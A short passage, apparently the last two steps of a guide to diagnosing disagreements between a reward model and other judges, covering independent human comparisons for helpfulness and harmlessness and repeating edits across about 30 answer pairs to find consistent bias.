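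6. **Ask people.** Have several people compare the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, without seeing any scores. If they are evenly divided, a tie may be the best label. If they agree that A is more helpful and B is safer, the instruments probably give different weight to the two qualities, and someone has to decide which balance the score should reflect.
7. **Look for the same pattern elsewhere.** Repeat the edits on about 30 other pairs in which a full answer competes with a referral. Some disagreements will occur by chance, at a rate that depends on each instrument's accuracy. If the same edit keeps reversing the reward model's choice, the developer has found a consistent bias and can correct it with new training pairs.
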